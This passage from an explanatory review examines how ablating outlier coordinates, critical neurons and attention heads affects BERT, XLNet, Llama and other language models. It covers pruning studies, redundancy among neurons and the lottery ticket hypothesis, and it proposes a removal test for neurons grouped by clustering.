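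Zeroing both coordinates in all 12 blocks changes 48 of BERT's 110 million parameters. This raised the loss on masked words from 2.30 to 4.53, so the typical probability of the correct word fell from about 10% to 1%. Zeroing two random coordinates instead left the loss at 2.31. In XLNet, zeroing the two most damaging coordinates raised the loss from 5.2 to 8.4, though XLNet was already predicting badly in this test.

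The damage to fine-tuned models was also severe, but most of it disappeared when Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the coordinates before fine-tuning:

| Task | Full BERT | Random pair zeroed after fine-tuning | 308 and 381 zeroed after fine-tuning | 308 and 381 zeroed before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.5 | +0.1 | −20.8 | −1.7 |
| MRPC | 87.2 | −1.1 | −8.6 | −1.1 |
| MNLI | 84.1 | +0.3 | −27.9 | −1.4 |
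| QNLI | 90.6 | 0.0 | −12.2 | −2.3 |
| QQP | 89.8 | +0.1 | −13.0 | −0.7 |
| RTE | 61.7 | +0.5 | −10.0 | −0.7 |
| STS-B | 88.8 | 0.0 | −44.1 | −1.6 |

The finished model depends on coordinates 308 and 381, but fine-tuning can largely make up for their absence. A probe is similar to the model in the last column because it is trained after the researcher has chosen its inputs. It could therefore do well without the two coordinates, and a study based on probes would then count them as redundant.

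Multilingual BERT is fragile in the same way. Zeroing just three of its coordinates in every block raised its loss from 1.93 to 6.92. Antverg and Belinkov found that about 400 neurons in layer 2 can be removed, but they zeroed neurons in only one layer at a time. The next block's γ and β were intact, so it could restore an unusually large value at the same coordinate. This could explain why the results differ even though Antverg and Belinkov's forward and reversed rankings together should cover nearly every neuron in the layer.

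The results for BERT-base support this explanation. Zeroing its two outliers in only the first or only the last block did little harm, but zeroing them in the last two blocks raised the loss to 2.67, and the damage grew as Kovaleva and colleagues included more blocks. A test on a single layer can therefore miss a coordinate that matters throughout the network.

Training produces the outliers. When Kovaleva and colleagues pretrained a smaller BERT from scratch, one coordinate began to stand out after roughly 50,000 steps, about when the loss started to fall. Two published copies of BERT-base have outliers at different positions, so the architecture does not determine that coordinate 308 becomes an outlier.

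### Large values that matter less

A coordinate can have very large values without much influence on predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate contributes to the cosine similarity between randomly chosen tokens. In XLNet's layers 10 and 11, a single coordinate accounted for at least 99% of the average similarity. One coordinate in XLNet's final layer averages 180, while the others average about −0.08.

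They then zeroed coordinates one at a time in the last four layers and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In XLNet's final layer, removing the dominant coordinate had almost no effect. The mismatch between a coordinate's size and its influence was milder in BERT. Kovaleva and colleagues found damage in XLNet, but they zeroed their coordinates in every layer and chose the ones that did the most harm, so the two findings don't conflict.

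Dominant coordinates can also distort the cosine similarities that Sajjad and colleagues used to choose layers. If one coordinate dominates both a block's input and its output, the two vectors will look nearly identical whatever the block does to the other 767 coordinates. This may partly explain why their rule selected XLNet's upper layers. Standardizing each coordinate, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, removes the distortion. After Timkey and van Schijndel did this, similarities between word vectors agreed better with human judgments in nearly all layers.

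### A handful of neurons in large language models

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, examined 21 larger language models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added random noise to a model's input and ranked its neurons by how much their activations changed. They then zeroed neurons from the top of the list until perplexity had risen at least tenfold, which took between 3 and 45 neurons.

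In Qwen2.5-72B, zeroing three neurons raised perplexity from 10 to about 22,400, and the model then scored zero on all seven benchmarks tested. The paper's abstract attributes a rise of 20 orders of magnitude to a 72-billion-parameter model, but that figure is for the much smaller Gemma-7B. Most of the critical neurons are in the down-projection, the last step of the feed-forward network, so they differ from the neurons in the BERT study, which are layer outputs.

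Qin and colleagues also zeroed every combination of the four critical neurons in two small Llama models. The table gives the resulting perplexities:

| Critical neurons zeroed | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

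Each of the four neurons seems dispensable when tested alone, and removing three of them harms the model only moderately. The model fails only when all four are removed, so they are redundant with one another but essential as a group. A method that tests one neuron at a time would mark all four for removal.

The model may mainly need these neurons to produce a large value in the right place, rather than to carry detailed information. In Llama-3.3-70B, zeroing the seven critical neurons raised perplexity to 3.9 million, from 5.5, but reversing their signs raised it only to 26. If later layers depended on detailed information from these neurons, reversing the signs should have done great harm. Qin and colleagues suggest a possible link to attention sinks, tokens that attract heavy attention regardless of their meaning.

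### Pruning attention heads

Researchers had already found much the same pattern in attention heads. Each block of BERT-base has 12 heads, which work in parallel and have their own weights. Removing a head takes away one contribution to the layer's 768 output coordinates but leaves all the coordinates in place, so redundancy among heads is distinct from redundancy among neurons.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from a BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, without retraining it. They could remove most heads individually with little effect. Reducing any one layer to its best head never lowered accuracy by more than a point, and none of those changes was statistically significant.

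If these savings simply added up, BERT could manage with 12 of its 144 heads, a reduction of 92%. To find out how many it could lose at once, Michel and colleagues estimated each head's importance as

average over examples of |∂loss / ∂ξ|,

where ξ is a switch that multiplies the head's output and normally equals 1. The score measures how sharply the loss would respond to a small turn of the switch. Removing the least important heads first, they could prune about 40% of BERT's heads before accuracy dropped sharply. Pruning half of them made BERT up to 17.5% faster when it processed many examples together.

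A large English-to-French translation model tolerated less pruning, up to about 20% of its heads. Heads that connect the translation to the source sentence were especially important. Reducing the last layer of these heads to a single head lowered BLEU, a measure of translation quality, by at least 13.5 points from a starting score of 36.

Some of this redundancy develops during training. In a smaller translation model, Michel and colleagues found that pruning after one or two passes over the data lowered the model's score in proportion to the number of heads removed, so the heads were about equally important. From the tenth pass onward, they could prune up to 40% of the heads and keep 85% to 90% of the original score.

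Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed a larger share of heads by learning which ones to switch off. They gave each head a gate and added a penalty that favored closing it. In an English-to-Russian model, they pruned 38 of the 48 encoder heads and lost only 0.15 BLEU. The last heads to be pruned were specialized, often with a recognizable linguistic role. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a simplified mathematical model of attention, which needs roughly one head for each hidden feature in the data and can lose the rest.

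### Similar heads, and lottery tickets

In *On Attention Redundancy*, Bian, Huang and colleagues (2021) used a method closer to that of the neuron-clustering study. They compared BERT-base's 144 heads by how each distributes attention over a sentence's tokens. Heads in the same layer or in neighboring layers were the most alike. This pattern barely changed with fine-tuning or between tasks, and it appeared even when the input was a random sequence of tokens.

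They then grouped similar heads, pruned on that basis and fine-tuned the smaller model. On most GLUE tasks, they could remove up to 75% to 85% of the heads with comparable results. Michel and colleagues reached only about 40%, but they pruned after fine-tuning, so the remaining heads could not adapt. The higher figure therefore reflects both the similarity between heads and the model's ability to relearn a task.

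Several studies from 2020 tested the lottery ticket hypothesis on BERT, the idea that a large network contains a much smaller subnetwork that can learn a task about as well by itself. According to Kovaleva and colleagues' summary of these studies, BERT's largest weights form subnetworks that come close to the full model after retraining. When researchers removed whole heads and feed-forward networks instead of individual weights, the best subnetworks did not quite match the full model. But even the worst of them performed much better after retraining than the worst subnetworks made by removing individual weights.

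BERT can tolerate this kind of pruning and still depend on two coordinates. Pruning by size keeps the largest weights, so it would tend to spare the outliers. Kovaleva and colleagues also found that the damage comes from targeting the same position in every layer, which most pruning of individual weights doesn't do.

### Six neurons that back one another up

More recent work has looked for small groups of neurons with a specific function. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied feed-forward units in Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 10 million prompts, they estimated which units most affected the next word. They grouped units that repeatedly ranked among the most influential on the same prompts, then tested the groups on new prompts.

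One group consists of six units, one in each of six layers. After the word "an", these units make words that start with a vowel more likely, but they don't determine whether the model predicts "an" itself. For "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally predicts "essential", but it predicts "crucial" when the group is removed.

Shilov and colleagues measured changes in the model's next-word probabilities with KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities stay the same. On prompts ending in "an", removing the six units gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random units usually had almost no effect. They also tried keeping those six units and four generally active ones while removing the other feed-forward units in those layers, about 86,000. The median divergence was only 0.053.

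To see how the six units work together, they left the other units in those layers switched off and tried every combination of the six on 100 prompts. The six contribute unequally but can partly replace one another. The average divergence was 0.06 with all six present, and it stayed between 0.06 and 0.07 when they removed any one, even the strongest. Removing the strongest and one particular partner raised it to 0.65, removing a third unit as well raised it to 2.20, and removing all six raised it to 4.56.

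Clustering by correlation could easily miss this kind of redundancy. Two units may both favor vowels after "an" but respond to different things elsewhere, so their activations could correlate only weakly over a whole text. Other units may have strongly correlated activations but affect later layers differently, so the model could need both. Removing units in combination tests whether one can compensate for the loss of another. The grouping step in this study also relies on statistics, since it counts which units tend to matter on the same prompts, but the conclusion about backup is based on the removals.

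Some groups lack this protection. In a group that copies names from earlier in a prompt, removing one unit raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Small groups also explain only part of the model's behavior. Groups of up to 128 units passed the tests for at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline.

Other 2026 research on individual neurons also concerns feed-forward units. Shilov and colleagues describe a study that found, in one layer of the same Llama model, 28 units that perform addition, including in questions about months and weekdays. Another study traced how small sets of units make verbs agree with their subjects. None of these studies directly tests the claim about BERT and XLNet, which is about the coordinates of layer outputs.

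A similar removal test could be run on those coordinates. For each group found by clustering, a researcher could keep one neuron, replace the others with values predicted from it, and have BERT fill in masked words. This would be fairer than setting the others to zero, because later blocks were trained with a signal at every coordinate. If the replaced neurons are close copies of the one kept, BERT's predictions should hardly change.
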